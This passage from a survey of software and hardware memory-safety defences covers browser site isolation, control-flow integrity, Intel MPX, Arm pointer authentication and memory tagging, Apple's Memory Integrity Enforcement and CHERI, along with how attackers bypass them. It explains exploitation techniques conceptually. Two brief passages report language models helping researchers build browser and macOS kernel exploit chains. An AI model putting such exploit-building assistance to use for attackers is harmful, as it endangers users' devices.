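Memory use had increased much more in laboratory tests. One page with many frames used 89 percent more memory when loaded alone. The increase was smaller in real use because people keep several tabs open, and Chrome can put frames from the same site in one process across tabs. If Google had relied on the laboratory figures, it might well have decided that the design used too much memory.

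In the six months after the release, Chrome received two reports of bugs that let one site read another's data, down from nine in the six months before. Site isolation made both bugs harmless on desktops. These numbers are small, and researchers soon turned to bugs in the isolation itself. PortSwigger's *Confining untrustworthy code* mentions several that Google fixed in 2019. Phones have less memory, so when site isolation reached Android that year, it covered only sites that users log in to, according to Chromium's *Site Isolation Design Document*.

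Mozilla began the same work for Firefox in April 2018 and started the rollout in May 2021. Mozilla engineer Anny Gakhokidze said that only separate operating system processes could protect memory against such attacks (The Hacker News, 2021).

### Sandboxing one library at a time

Site isolation does not help if the malicious file and the valuable data belong to the same site. *Retrofitting Fine Grain Isolation in the Firefox Renderer* (Narayan, Disselkoen and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a Gmail user who follows a link to a page on sites.google.com. The page plays a malicious audio file, which exploits a bug in the audio library and takes over the process. Because Gmail and the page both count as google.com, the attacker may now control the user's mail.

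RLBox puts individual libraries in sandboxes inside the browser, much as Bernstein had suggested for JPEG decoders. Confining a library is easier than protecting the browser from the library's output, because Firefox's code was written to trust its libraries. A compromised image decoder could return a false length and cause an overflow in the browser outside the sandbox. RLBox uses the C++ type system to mark everything that comes out of a sandbox as tainted, and the program will not compile until a programmer has added the necessary checks. Six libraries needed 35 short checking functions in total, and sandboxing each library took a little over two days on average.

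Narayan and colleagues compared two ways to build the sandboxes. Adding instructions that confine a library to its own region of memory slowed page loads by 3 percent and raised peak memory use by 25 percent. Running libraries in separate processes slowed page loads by 13 percent and raised memory use by 18 percent. Firefox needed the extra memory only while it decoded a file.

Mozilla first used RLBox to sandbox a little-used font library, in Firefox 74 for Linux and Firefox 75 for Macs. The library ran 85 percent slower, an overhead that has ruled out many other defenses, but users could not notice because fonts account for so little of a page's load time. RLBox cannot replace site isolation, since an attacker who controls the JavaScript engine already controls the page, and confining the engine this way would achieve little. But RLBox takes far less work to build, and developers can add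 it where the risk is greatest.

### Why browser makers could rebuild

Site isolation was a larger change than most of the re-architectures that failed. It succeeded partly because Google controlled nearly all the code involved, as IBM had with the System/38, and could edit 9,000 files without asking anyone else. Google did not have that control over plug-ins such as Flash, which relied on access to the user's files and microphone, so Chrome in 2008 ran them outside the sandbox with the user's full privileges.

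Website operators also had to change almost nothing. Tahoma, an earlier research browser, isolated sites only if their operators published a list of the addresses that belonged together. Chrome's developers required their design to work with existing sites. In 2008 they visited the 500 most popular websites by hand and fixed whatever did not work. A decade later, site isolation led to about 20 reports of bugs in Chrome, none serious enough to switch it off. Both the 2008 design and site isolation used ordinary operating system processes, so users did not need new hardware.

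Competition probably also helped adoption, though this is harder to show. Chrome was a newcomer in 2008 with no existing architecture to preserve, and Google promoted the sandbox from the start. Mozilla's later adoption of site isolation is weaker evidence of competition, because Spectre threatened Firefox's users directly.

### Escapes in 2025 and 2026

To take over a computer through a modern browser, an attacker usually needs one exploit to control a rendering process and at least one more to escape the sandbox. In March 2025 the security firm Kaspersky reported a spying campaign that infected Windows computers as soon as the victim opened a link in Chrome. The attackers escaped the sandbox through a logic error rather than a memory error. Under some conditions, Chrome's system for passing messages between processes supplied the wrong handle, a reference to an operating system object.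 Mozilla's developers then looked for the same pattern in Firefox and found that a compromised process could obtain a more powerful handle than intended.

Provos and colleagues warned in 2003 that attackers would target the interface between the two halves of a program. Most of the serious browser-kernel bugs in the 2008 survey came from unchecked requests, and a memory-safe language would not prevent such mistakes.

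Language models have begun to make such chains easier to build. In 2026, Carlini and colleagues, working with Anthropic's model, combined a browser exploit the model had written with a sandbox escape and an operating system flaw. The resulting web page could write to the kernel's memory when someone visited it. In another case, they turned a browser exploit into a way for one website to read another's data. Sandboxes still force attackers to find several bugs instead of one, but this is less of an obstacle when a model can search for all of them.

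## 2005 to 2026: control-flow integrity and its partial deployment

Control-flow integrity (CFI) acts just before a program jumps to an address that an attacker may have corrupted, whereas a sandbox matters only after the attacker has taken over the process. By 2024, all the most common operating systems supported some form of CFI. Many programs do not use the shipped versions, which allow more jumps than the original idea did.

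### Checking one indirect call

Limiting a program's jumps to permitted destinations was not new in 2005, and the PaX Team had proposed something similar two years before. But Abadi, Budiu and colleagues (2005), in *Control-Flow Integrity*, gave the idea a precise definition, a working implementation and a proof for a simplified machine. They required every program to follow a control-flow graph, a map of all its legitimate jumps that someone draws up before the program runs. Their example is a function that sorts two arrays, one in ascending and one in descending order:

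```c
bool lt(int p, int q) { return p < q; }
bool gt(int p, int q) { return p > q; }

void sort2(int *up, int *down, int n) {
    sort(up, n, lt);      /* ascending */
    sort(down, n, gt);    /* descending */
}
```

The function `sort` receives a pointer to `lt` or `gt` and calls whichever one it got. This is an indirect call, because the destination is in a variable. The graph permits these jumps:

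| Jump | Permitted destinations | Label |
|---|---|---|
| `sort` calls the comparison function | The start of `lt` or `gt` | 17 |
| `lt` or `gt` returns | The point in `sort` just after that call | 23 |
| `sort` returns | The point in `sort2` after either call to `sort` | 55 |

A tool writes the label into the program's code at each destination and adds a check before each jump. Before `sort` calls the comparison function, the check copies the pointer into a register and looks for label 17 at that address. If the label is there, the call goes ahead. If an attacker has replaced the pointer with the address of a library function that runs shell commands, the program aborts because that function does not carry label 17. The two calls to `sort` itself need no check because their destination is fixed in code that the attacker cannot change.

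Abadi and colleagues assumed that the attacker could read and change all the program's data. Canaries and ASLR fail against such an attacker because they depend on secrets. CFI needs only read-only code, non-executable data (which DEP provides) and labels that appear nowhere else in the code.

### Returns and shadow stacks

Researchers call indirect calls and jumps the forward edges of the graph, and returns the backward edges. Labels work less well for returns. In the example, `sort` may return to either of two places, so an attacker could make the first call return to the point after the second, and the program would never sort the second array. A function with hundreds of callers has hundreds of permitted places to return to, although only one is correct at any moment.

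A shadow stack solves this by keeping a second copy of each return address. Every call stores the address on both stacks, and every return compares the two copies and stops the program if they differ. The second copy is hard to protect because the program must keep changing it. Android's software version hides the shadow stack at a random address, which an information leak can expose.

Software shadow stacks are also vulnerable on PC processors because the call instruction writes the return address to ordinary memory, where another thread can change it before the added code copies it. LLVM's developers removed their version for 64-bit PCs for this reason, according to Houy and Bartel. Microsoft tested a software shadow stack called Return Flow Guard and found a similar flaw, as well as a weakness to information leaks. Arm processors avoid this problem because they first put the return address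 in a register.

Intel moved the shadow stack into hardware as part of its Control-flow Enforcement Technology (CET), introduced in its 11th-generation processors. The ordinary call and return instructions maintain and check the shadow stack, and ordinary writes cannot modify it. Most existing programs can use it without recompiling. The exceptions are programs with their own code for leaving several functions at once, for example after an error deep in a chain of calls. Arm processors can instead sign return addresses, a method called pointer authentication.

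### What the prototype cost and what it left out

The 2005 prototype rewrote compiled Windows programs, so it did not need their source code. It slowed standard benchmarks by 16 percent on average, with a worst case of 45 percent for a chess program, and made program files 8 percent larger. An earlier system that checked jumps by interpreting the program's machine code had more than doubled the chess program's running time.

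Abadi and colleagues also studied known attacks by hand and concluded that CFI would have stopped the exploits used by Blaster and Slammer. They found that it would not have stopped Nimda, which caused a server to start a dangerous program through a legitimate call.

The prototype was much less precise than the `sort` example suggests. It let every indirect call reach any function whose address the program used as a pointer anywhere. A more precise graph requires working out which addresses each pointer can hold, which no analysis can do exactly for every program. Labels also lose some precision. If one call may reach only function A and another may reach A or B, a simple scheme gives A and B the same label, so the first call can also reach B. The paper suggested duplicating A or giving it more than one label.

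Libraries caused a more practical problem, because the graph has to cover the whole program, but real programs load libraries that other companies built, sometimes while running. Abadi and colleagues acknowledged that their method had difficulty with unexpected libraries and code generated at run time. They thought most software was static enough, since even the Apache web server lists its modules in a configuration file before it starts. But such a list only identifies the libraries to analyze. Someone still has to process them all together, and repeat the work when one changes.

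### How the products loosened the rule

Each company that shipped CFI made the graph simpler, so that developers could build libraries separately or the processor could check jumps quickly. The differences are easiest to see by asking where an attacker could redirect the comparison call in `sort`:

| Scheme | Permitted destinations of the call |
|---|---|
| Exact graph | `lt` and `gt` |
| Clang CFI | Any eligible function that takes two integers and returns a true-or-false value |
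| Microsoft Control Flow Guard | Any function that the compiler marked as a possible target of an indirect call |
| Intel indirect branch tracking | Any place that starts with the processor's label instruction |

Microsoft released Control Flow Guard in November 2014, nine years after the paper. Two of the paper's authors worked at Microsoft Research. The compiler lists every function that the program uses as a pointer or makes available to other programs. When Windows loads the program, it turns these lists into a map with two bits for every 16 bytes of address space, and the program checks this map before each indirect call. This is close to what the 2005 prototype did for calls. However, Control Flow Guard does not check returns, so on its own it does not prevent return-oriented programming.

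Clang's version came out of work at Google and is stricter because it compares types. To find all the functions of each type, the compiler has to process the whole program at link time, which takes much more memory and processor time. In a special mode for separate libraries, each protected library contains a function that checks whether a given address in it is a valid target for a given type. Unprotected libraries lack this function, so Clang's scheme allows every call into them.

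Intel's branch tracking is the other half of CET. After an indirect call or jump, the next instruction must be a special label, or the processor raises an error. Budiu, Erlingsson and Abadi wrote in their 2005 paper with Jay Ligatti that hardware support was unrealistic in the near future. Their *Architectural Support for Software-Based Protection* (2006) then proposed replacing the software checks with single instructions. The 2005 design used different labels for different sets of destinations, whereas Intel provides only one for all 64-bit code. A later scheme for Linux, FineIBT, restores some precision by adding a software check of the function's type after the label.

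Microsoft developed a stricter successor to Control Flow Guard, eXtended Flow Guard (XFG). The compiler puts a 64-bit number, derived mainly from a function's type, just before the function, and the caller checks it. Libraries can therefore work together without a shared list. If the number does not match, XFG falls back on Control Flow Guard's map, so calls to older libraries still work. Becker and colleagues found that some functions Microsoft had deliberately excluded from that map still carried a valid number, which made them reachable again. At the time of their 2024 paper, XFG was undocumented and available only in preview builds of Windows.

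The comparison excludes RAP, grsecurity's commercial defense, because the number of systems using it could not be established. RAP may protect grsecurity's customers well, but outsiders cannot reliably estimate its overall effect without that number.

### Measuring coverage

Becker and colleagues looked for the function that Clang adds to each protected library or program. Android had used CFI in some components since version 8.1, released in 2017, but coverage varied greatly among the newer phones they examined:

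| Phone | Programs protected | Libraries protected | Kernel modules protected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xiaomi 13 | 47.9% | 65.2% | 100% |
| Google Pixel 7 | 7.3% | 16.8% | 100% |
| Samsung Galaxy S22 | 7.3% | 12.2% | 100% |
| Oppo Reno 8 5G | 6.3% | 8.3% | 0% |
| Vivo V25 | 5.8% | 6.8% | 0% |

On the Vivo phone, 94 percent of programs had no protection. The few protected programs loaded mostly unprotected libraries, and the standard C library was never protected on any of the phones. GrapheneOS, a version of Android designed for security, had almost the same coverage as Google's own version. Coverage changed noticeably only with a new Android release, and it had stopped growing.

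Houy and Bartel report a much higher figure for Android 13, 28.7 percent, but the difference seems to come mainly from their counting kernel modules (pieces of the kernel that load separately) with all the other files. On Becker and colleagues' Pixel 7, 15 percent of the programs and libraries were protected. Adding the 241 kernel modules, all of them protected, raises the share to 28.9 percent. Both figures can therefore be right, but the lower one better reflects how well ordinary programs are protected.

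The studies also report different rates of shadow stack use, and kernel modules explain only part of the difference. Houy and Bartel found shadow stacks in 31.6 percent of Android 13's files. Becker and colleagues' counts for the Pixel 7 work out to about 16 percent when kernel modules are included and almost zero when they are excluded.

On desktop Linux, Houy and Bartel found CFI in 0.22 percent of Debian's files and 0.08 percent of Ubuntu's in 2022. These numbers may be too high, because their tool also wrongly flagged 110 of 80,770 files (0.14 percent) on systems released before Clang had CFI. The tool did not check for Intel's labels, which the main distributions were already adding to their programs by default. But Becker and colleagues found that in September 2023 Debian, Ubuntu, Fedora and Arch Linux did not ship kernels that could enforce either half of CET for those programs.

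Android's advantage over desktop Linux came from central control. Google's developers patched Clang's scheme until Android's components ran without crashing, and could enable it in the build files. On a Linux distribution, the developers of each program mostly decide whether to enable it. Distributions also usually compile with GCC, whose option protects only one kind of C++ call and requires rebuilding GCC to include it.

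CFI was far more widely used in Windows. In a preview build of Windows 11 for PCs, 85.7 percent of files used XFG, 11.7 percent used only Control Flow Guard and 2.63 percent had neither. In a second build, for Arm processors, 92 percent of files used pointer authentication to protect returns. These figures cover Windows itself, so they do not measure how many outside developers had adopted CFI.

### What breaks in practice

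The looser scheme spread further because it was easier to deploy, as a small experiment in 2017 shows. Engineers at the security firm Trail of Bits tried to compare Control Flow Guard with Clang CFI on osquery, a monitoring program from Facebook. According to *The Challenges of Deploying Security Mitigations*, they enabled Control Flow Guard in about 15 minutes by changing two lines of a build script. The Clang version still did not run after weeks of work and two bug reports to Clang's developers.

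The osquery program includes copies of all its libraries and their dependencies. Clang CFI required the engineers to rebuild all of them with the protection on. If they missed one, the linker gave no warning and the program crashed later. Control Flow Guard, by contrast, let them mix protected and unprotected code.

They then tried strongSwan, a VPN program, and ran into a different problem. Its C code imitates object-oriented programming by calling functions through pointers of a slightly different type. The C standard forbids this, but it works on ordinary computers. Clang lets developers exempt particular functions from the checks, but strongSwan would have needed exemptions for almost every indirect call.

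Xu, Ghaffarinia and colleagues (2019), in *ConFIRM*, tested such problems more systematically. They wrote 24 small programs that used features common in commercial software, such as error handling, code generated at run time and callbacks, in which a program gives another component a function to call later. They ran the applicable tests with 12 CFI implementations and checked both whether the program still worked and whether CFI blocked an attack on it. In about 47 percent of the combinations, the program failed or the attack succeeded. Results for six of the implementations show how differently they failed:

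| Implementation | Program still worked | Program worked and attack failed |
|---|---|---|
| Clang on Linux, with shadow stack | 100% | 67% |
| Control Flow Guard | 100% | 59% |
| Clang on Windows, with shadow stack | 100% | 57% |
| GCC's check of C++ calls | 100% | 33% |
| OFI, a research system for Windows | 83% | 71% |
| Reins, an earlier version of OFI | 50% | 38% |

The four compiler features broke none of the test programs, but they left many attacks possible. OFI blocked the most attacks but broke about one program in six. A company with millions of customers can hardly ship a defense that breaks so many programs, so the compiler developers' choice makes commercial sense. The 47 percent figure, however, weights rare and common features equally, so it does not mean that 47 percent of real programs would fail.

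One attack defeated all 12 implementations by having one thread repeatedly overwrite another's return address until a write landed between the check and the return. Xu and colleagues suspected that software could prevent this only by removing return instructions, probably with too much overhead. They could not test Intel's hardware shadow stack, which was not yet available.

### Automatic repair

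Houy, Kreyssig and Bartel (2025), in *CFIGHTER*, try to automate the work that defeated Trail of Bits. Their tool, CFIghter, builds a program with Clang CFI and runs the program's own tests. When a check stops a legitimate call, the tool proceeds as follows:

1. It finds the call that failed and exempts the function being called.
2. It rebuilds the program and repeats the test.
3. If the test still fails, it exempts the calling function, then that function's caller, and finally a whole source file.
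4. It stops when the test passes or it has no wider exemption to try.

Three of the four GNU and Linux software packages in the experiment passed all their tests without any exemptions. The fourth, util-linux, failed 48 of 234 tests, and CFIghter repaired 46 of them in a little over two hours. About 89 percent of the program's indirect call sites kept their checks. Switching off CFI for the one library that caused most of the failures would have left 84 percent of the sites protected. CFIghter's more selective search improved on that by only about five percentage points because every exemption covered a whole source file.

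CFIghter can repair only what the tests exercise. The util-linux tests ran about half of its lines, so a user could still trigger a false positive in the other half. CFIghter also does not support checks between separately built libraries, which Android needs. It could save developers much of the work on a self-contained program, but osquery's many outside libraries would remain a problem.

### Is weak CFI worth having?

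Critics of the looser schemes have good evidence. An attacker can build fake C++ objects that make a program call a series of its own functions, each at a permitted entry point. This works against Control Flow Guard and Intel's branch tracking, but type checks normally prevent it. Other attacks work even with an exact control-flow graph. For example, if a program makes a legitimate indirect call to a function that starts other programs, an attacker who can change the call's arguments can choose which program it starts. The defense doesn't stop this because the call still goes to a permitted function.

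Becker and colleagues consider CFI's benefit on Android close to nonexistent as long as protected programs load unprotected libraries. But they also argue that CFI makes attacks harder, because an attacker may have to design a new technique for each program and some bugs may no longer be enough to take control.

A little direct evidence for this comes from *A Practical Guideline and Taxonomy to LLVM’s Control Flow Integrity* (2025), which tests Clang CFI against public attacks on four real vulnerabilities. CFI stopped two. One used an overflow to replace a function pointer in sudo, a tool that runs commands with administrator rights, and the other corrupted a similar pointer in a speech synthesizer. CFI missed the other two, but these only crashed the program and did not redirect it, so CFI could not have been expected to catch them. None of the attackers had tried to get around CFI, so the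 tests have the same limitation as Cowan's 1998 tests of StackGuard.

The case for weak CFI is therefore strongest on Windows, where it covers nearly the whole operating system and developers can add it in minutes. Abadi and colleagues pointed out in 2005 that even a single label for all functions prevents calls into the middle of a function. This removes many of the code fragments attackers would otherwise use. Clang's rule is stricter, but on most Android phones an attacker can avoid it by choosing a different library. For an attacker who already controls a program's memory, these gaps in coverage probably matter more than the difference between the two rules.

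## 2013 to 2026: hardware checks in Intel MPX, Arm processors and CHERI

CFI limits where a corrupted pointer can lead, but it does not stop an attacker from corrupting the pointer. Processor designers tried to do more in hardware, either by blocking the bad read or write itself or by making a tampered pointer unusable. Four such designs had very different fates, and they differ mainly in where they keep the extra information about a pointer:

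| Design | Where the extra information is | What it blocks | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel MPX | Separate tables of bounds | Spatial errors | Withdrawn |
| Arm pointer authentication | A signature in the pointer's unused top bits | Use of altered pointers | On throughout Apple's system software |
| Arm memory tagging | A 4-bit tag in the pointer and one for each 16 bytes of memory | Most spatial and temporal errors | On by default in new iPhones, optional on Android |
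| CHERI | A pointer twice the usual size | Spatial errors, and temporal ones with extra work | Research boards and prototype chips |

### Intel MPX

Intel announced its Memory Protection Extensions (MPX) in 2013 and included them in its Skylake processors from late 2015. MPX closely resembled SoftBound, a research compiler that kept each pointer's bounds in a table, but MPX used special processor instructions to do this. To use it, programmers only had to add two compiler options. Older processors ignored the new instructions, so developers could ship the same compiled program to every customer.

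Skylake had four new registers, each of which held the lower and upper bounds of one pointer. Since most programs use far more than four pointers, they had to keep the other bounds in memory. A program that loaded a stored pointer went through these steps:

1. It loaded the pointer.
2. It used part of the address where the pointer was stored to find an entry in a directory, which gave the location of a bounds table.
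3. It used another part of that address to find the pointer's entry in the table. The entry held the two bounds and a copy of the pointer.
4. If the copy matched the pointer, the processor put the bounds in a register. If not, it gave the pointer unlimited bounds.
5. Before using the pointer, the program compared the address with each bound in turn.

Step 4 solved SoftBound's problem with unprotected libraries. In the earlier example, the library function `grow` moved a buffer without updating its bounds, so the next legal write crashed the program. MPX would have detected that the pointer had changed and allowed the write, but it would also have allowed any illegal write through that pointer. In one video encoder, every dynamically allocated object came from a function that returned pointers without bounds, so MPX did not protect those objects.

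The tables also used a lot of memory. Each table covered 1 MB of the program's memory, which has room for 131,072 8-byte pointers. Each pointer's entry took 32 bytes, so a full table needed 4 MB.

Oleksenko, Kuvaiskii and colleagues (2017), in *Intel MPX Explained*, tested MPX on 38 benchmark programs with GCC and with Intel's own compiler:

| What MPX checked | Slowdown with GCC | Slowdown with Intel's compiler |
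|---|---|---|
| Writes only, against the bounds of whole objects | 29% | 18% |
| Reads and writes, against the bounds of whole objects | 139% | 46% |
| Reads and writes, against the bounds of single fields (default) | 152% | 47% |

AddressSanitizer, which needs no special hardware, was about as fast as MPX with Intel's compiler. MPX was slow partly because Skylake could run the most common form of check on only one of its execution units, so the checks had to wait for one another. Looking up bounds in the tables was slower still. A test program that did little except store pointers took five times as long with MPX.

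The results for servers varied widely. The Apache web server kept 95 percent of its normal throughput because the network was the bottleneck, but its memory use rose from 9.4 to 120 MB. Memcached, which keeps frequently used data in memory, handled only about half its normal number of requests.

MPX also broke correct programs. C programmers often declare an array of one element at the end of a structure and then reserve space for more. MPX allowed access to only the first element, so Oleksenko and colleagues had to edit 7 of the 38 programs. Even after these edits, 13 percent of programs failed to build or run correctly with GCC and 21 percent with Intel's compiler. Most programs failed at the strictest setting, which did not give unlimited bounds to pointers from unprotected libraries.

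Multithreaded programs had a more basic problem, because MPX loaded a pointer and its bounds in separate steps. If another thread replaced both between those steps, the first thread could check one object's address against another object's bounds. A test program written to trigger this produced false alarms and missed real errors. The benchmark programs did not run into the problem, but Oleksenko and colleagues saw no simple fix that avoided slowing programs further.

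MPX could give strong protection against spatial errors, but it did not detect temporal errors. In a standard test, 64 attacks succeeded against ordinary GCC programs. MPX stopped all of them with the right settings, but 41 still succeeded with GCC's default settings, partly because a bug disabled the bounds checks on `memcpy`, the function that causes the overflow in `greet`.

GCC dropped MPX in version 9, and in July 2019 the Intel engineer Dave Hansen began removing it from Linux. Hansen (2019), in *x86*, explained that few people had adopted it, that Linux was the only mainstream operating system to support it widely, and that MPX was no longer worth maintaining. Linux 5.6 removed the last of the code from the kernel, and Phoronix's *Gutting Out Intel MPX Support To Be Finished Up* reported that Intel's future processors would not include MPX.

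Oleksenko and colleagues speculated that a processor able to run more checks at once might bring MPX's slowdown below 20 percent, so MPX's failure doesn't show that hardware bounds checks have to be slow. But that improvement would have required a new generation of chips, and developers had little reason to wait for one because AddressSanitizer also found temporal errors and broke none of the 38 programs.

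### Pointer authentication

Arm's pointer authentication does not check bounds. It lets a program detect that someone has changed a pointer, using the top bits of a 64-bit pointer, which are otherwise unused because no computer needs that many addresses. Apple's *Operating system integrity* describes how Apple's software signs return addresses. Before a function stores its return address, the processor calculates a short signature from the address, a secret key and the place on the stack where the address will be. Here is an example with invented values and a 16-bit signature:

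| Item | Value |
|---|---|
| Return address | `0x0000000100003f20` |
| Place on the stack | `0x000000016fdff4a8` |
| Signature | `0x5c3a` |
| Signed return address | `0x5c3a000100003f20` |

Before the function returns, the processor calculates the signature again. If it matches the one stored in the top bits of the address, the processor clears those bits and uses the address. Suppose an attacker has overflowed `name` in `greet` and replaced the return address with `0x0000000100007a10`. The correct signature for that address might be `0xe19b`, but the top bits contain `0x0000`, so the program aborts. A random guess at a 16-bit signature has a 1 in 65,536 chance of succeeding.

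Unlike a canary, the signature protects against a write that goes directly to the return address. Because the signature depends on the address's location on the stack, an attacker generally cannot copy a signed return address elsewhere. Apple is less strict with ordinary function pointers, whose signatures do not depend on where the program stores them. An attacker who can copy one signed function pointer over another can still redirect a call, much as with the looser forms of CFI.

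Signing return addresses causes few compatibility problems because the same function adds and checks the signature. Signing other pointers is harder because libraries pass them to one another, so they must all use the same rules for which pointers to sign and how.

Apple could coordinate the hardware and software changes that pointer authentication requires because it designs its own processors, maintains its own compiler and operating systems, and builds the apps that come with them. It introduced pointer authentication with the A12 processor in 2018 and now uses it in system software and built-in apps to protect return addresses, function pointers and several kinds of data pointer.

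In the first version, an attacker could make the processor run ahead of a check, as in the Spectre attacks, and test a guessed signature without crashing the program. The timing revealed whether the guess was right. Apple's *Memory Integrity Enforcement* mentions this flaw as one of the lessons the company applied to its next hardware defense.

### Memory tagging and the one-in-16 chance

Arm published its Memory Tagging Extension (MTE) in 2019. It is similar to HWASan, the testing tool that tags memory in software, but the processor checks the tags, which have 4 bits instead of 8. When a program asks for memory, the allocator picks one of 16 tags. It gives that tag to every 16-byte block of the new object and also stores it in the top bits of the pointer. The processor compares the two tags on every access and can stop the program if they differ.

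Suppose a program frees an object with tag 9 but keeps a pointer to it. The allocator reuses the memory and picks a new tag at random. The old pointer works only if the new tag is also 9, which has a probability of 1/16, so the check catches the error 15 times out of 16. If an attack needs two such accesses to objects with independent tags, it has a 1 in 256 chance of passing both checks.

If an allocator always gives neighboring objects different tags, the simplest overflows, which run directly into the next object, fail every time rather than by chance. But tags cannot stop an overflow from one field of an object into another, because both fields have the same tag. Tagging by the heap allocator also doesn't protect `greet`, whose buffer is on the stack.

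These odds give less protection to a server that restarts after every crash, because an attacker needs only 16 tries on average. Noh, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *ARM MTE Performance in Practice (Extended Version)* that they are more valuable against spyware. An attack fails 15 times out of 16, and a failure alerts the victim and may reveal the bug to the software's developer through the crash report. Companies that sell spyware pay millions of dollars for a good exploit and need to use it many times to recover the money.

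Tags take up little memory, since 4 bits for every 128 bits is about 3 percent. The effect on speed depends on the processor and on when it reports an error. In synchronous mode, the processor stops the program at the faulty instruction. In asynchronous mode, it only records the error, and the operating system normally notices the next time the program asks it for a service. Noh and colleagues measured both modes on benchmarks that keep the processor busy:

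| Processor | Benchmarks | Synchronous, average | Synchronous, worst | Asynchronous, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel 8 phone, fastest core | 2006 set | 56% | 564% | 8% |
| Pixel 8 phone, middle core | 2006 set | 23% | 83% | 18% |
| Pixel 8 phone, slowest core | 2006 set | 14% | 32% | 8% |
| AmpereOne server | 2006 set | 10% | 43% | Not offered |
| AmpereOne server | Part of the 2017 set | 3% | 14% | Not offered |
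| Apple M5 | Part of the 2017 set | 2% | 12% | Not offered |

The worst slowdown on the Pixel 8 came from a design decision in its fastest core, which made writes wait for one another while it checked their tags. Other cores did not have this problem. Ampere, which makes the server processor, confirmed a separate fault that the researchers had found and said it had already fixed the fault in its next chips. The overhead of memory tagging therefore depends on the processor's design, and the feature can slow a program by 1 percent on one core and make it run more than six times as long on another.

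### From an option on Android to a default on iPhones

Google offered MTE on Android to users who joined its program for people at high risk of attack. GrapheneOS, a security-focused version of Android, also used it on Pixel phones before Apple adopted it, according to The Eclectic Light Company's *Will Macs get Apple’s new memory protection?* (2025).

Researchers soon found a weakness in the Pixel version of MTE. A processor running ahead of a check could reveal through its timing whether a tag was right, as with Apple's first signed pointers. An attacker could therefore learn the tag instead of relying on a 1 in 16 chance of guessing it. Apple cites two studies, StickyTags and TikTag, which showed that attackers could use this leak to bypass MTE in Chrome and the Linux kernel.

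Apple considered Arm's original Memory Tagging Extension (MTE) good for finding bugs but too weak to stop attacks. It objected to asynchronous mode, which gives an attacker a moment to act before the program stops. It also wanted to stop overflows from tagged objects into global variables and other untagged memory, which the original MTE did not check. Apple worked with Arm on an improved specification, published in 2022. On September 9, 2025, it announced Memory Integrity Enforcement for all iPhone 17 models and the iPhone Air.

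The system combines three defenses. Apple's allocators put objects of different types on separate pages, so an attacker cannot easily place one kind of object where the program expects another. Tags protect small objects that share pages, which the allocators alone cannot keep apart. Changes to the processor and operating system keep the tags secret, including from attacks that exploit speculative execution.

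Apple's tag checks are always synchronous and are on by default for the kernel and more than 70 system processes. Other developers can turn them on for their apps. Apple reduced the number of checks by using tags only where the allocators alone don't provide enough protection. It also modeled how many checks the operating system would need before designing the chip, and gave up chip area, processor speed and memory to support them. A phone maker that buys its processor from one company and its operating system from another would have trouble coordinating this work.

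Apple's own attack team worked on the design from 2020 to 2025. It tried to rebuild six exploit chains that attackers had used against Apple's devices, replacing bugs where necessary, and could not get any to work. It also tried newer bugs that seemed most likely to remain exploitable. This was a harder test than running old exploits unchanged, the main test of StackGuard in 1998, but Apple chose the attacks and judged the results itself.

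In 2026, the security firm Calif built the first public exploit to corrupt kernel memory on an M5 Mac with Memory Integrity Enforcement enabled. According to a statement quoted in *Memory Integrity Enforcement Exploit* (2026), the exploit starts from an ordinary user account and ends with root access. It changes only data, so it does not need to forge a signed code pointer. Calif used two bugs, and Anthropic's Mythos Preview model helped the team find them and helped with the exploit. VPNCentral's *Researchers build first public macOS kernel exploit on Apple M5* reports that the team found the bugs on April 25 and had a working exploit by May 1.

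Calif withheld the technical details until Apple could release a fix, so outsiders could not tell at first whether the attack exposed a general weakness or depended on two unusual bugs. The attacker must also already be running code on the Mac, whereas the spyware Apple most wants to stop breaks in from outside. Still, Calif took only six days to defeat a defense that Apple had spent five years building.

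Memory tagging is spreading beyond phones. *Should Your Database Systems Use Hardware-Assisted Memory Safety Extensions in Production?* (Meignan--Masson, Fink and colleagues, 2026) measured an overhead of about 10 percent for six database systems on an AmpereOne server and found that the programs needed few changes. The paper also mentions ChkTag, a planned extension for the x86 processors in most PCs and servers, which may bring hardware memory protection back to x86 after MPX failed there.

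### How CHERI turns an address into a capability

CHERI, which the University of Cambridge and the research institute SRI International began in 2010, aims for certainty where tagging relies on chance. It revives the capability, a pointer that carries its own limits and that software cannot forge. An ordinary 64-bit pointer contains only an address. CHERI doubles its size and adds a hidden bit:

| Part | Size | Purpose |
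|---|---|---|
| Address | 64 bits | Where the pointer points |
| Bounds, permissions and type | 64 bits in total | Which memory the program may use through it, and how |
| Validity tag | 1 bit, kept outside the other 128 | Whether the capability is genuine |

On a CHERI processor, the pointer to `name` in `greet` carries bounds that cover 64 bytes. When `memcpy` tries to write the 65th byte, the processor stops the program. If an attacker finds another way to overwrite a stored pointer with ordinary data, the processor clears its validity tag and the program can no longer use it. A program can use an existing capability to make a new one with narrower bounds, but never wider ones.

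CHERI stores the bounds in the pointer itself, so the processor does not need the table lookups that slowed both MPX and Intel's iAPX 432. The program loads the address and bounds together, which avoids the mismatch between them that threads could cause in MPX. The protection also does not depend on a secret, so an information leak does not weaken it.

Temporal errors are CHERI's main gap. When a program frees an object, old capabilities to it remain valid unless software finds and revokes them. Researchers have built systems that do this, but CHERI's standard protection did not include revocation when the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory evaluated CHERI in a study published in 2025.

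### Porting software to Morello

Arm built a CHERI processor and a development board, both called Morello, for research. For full protection, developers have to recompile a program so that every pointer becomes a capability. A hybrid mode converts only the pointers that the programmer marks, which makes porting easier but leaves the others unprotected.

In the defense laboratory's study, 15 teams from companies and universities spent up to 12 months moving software to Morello, including a smart camera, drone components and a Python interpreter. *Biting the CHERI bullet* (Faily, 2025) analyzed their reports. One team moved a 216,650-line library by adding 10 lines and changing 39, about 0.02 percent of the code, a far smaller share than Checked C had required.

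But finding those few lines could take a long time. Some programs assumed that a pointer was the same size as an ordinary integer. The build tool CMake used pointer size to determine whether a computer was 32-bit or 64-bit, and Morello's 128-bit pointers broke that test. Another team could not install a Python package because the libraries it needed did not yet exist for Morello's operating system.

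Faily groups the obstacles into six kinds: dependence on other people's software, scarce knowledge, missing tools, reduced performance, an unstable platform and old code that needed cleaning up. Documentation was often out of date or written for experts. One team's debugger could not connect crashes to lines of source code, so its programmers had to print messages from the program instead. Many of these problems would affect any new platform, however good its security.

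Teams also found that CHERI's tools detected memory errors that other tools had missed, and that the code generally improved. One team argued that developers could test software on Morello even if they planned to run it on ordinary processors. That would make CHERI a testing tool like AddressSanitizer. Bounds checks have been easier to adopt for testing than for permanent protection.

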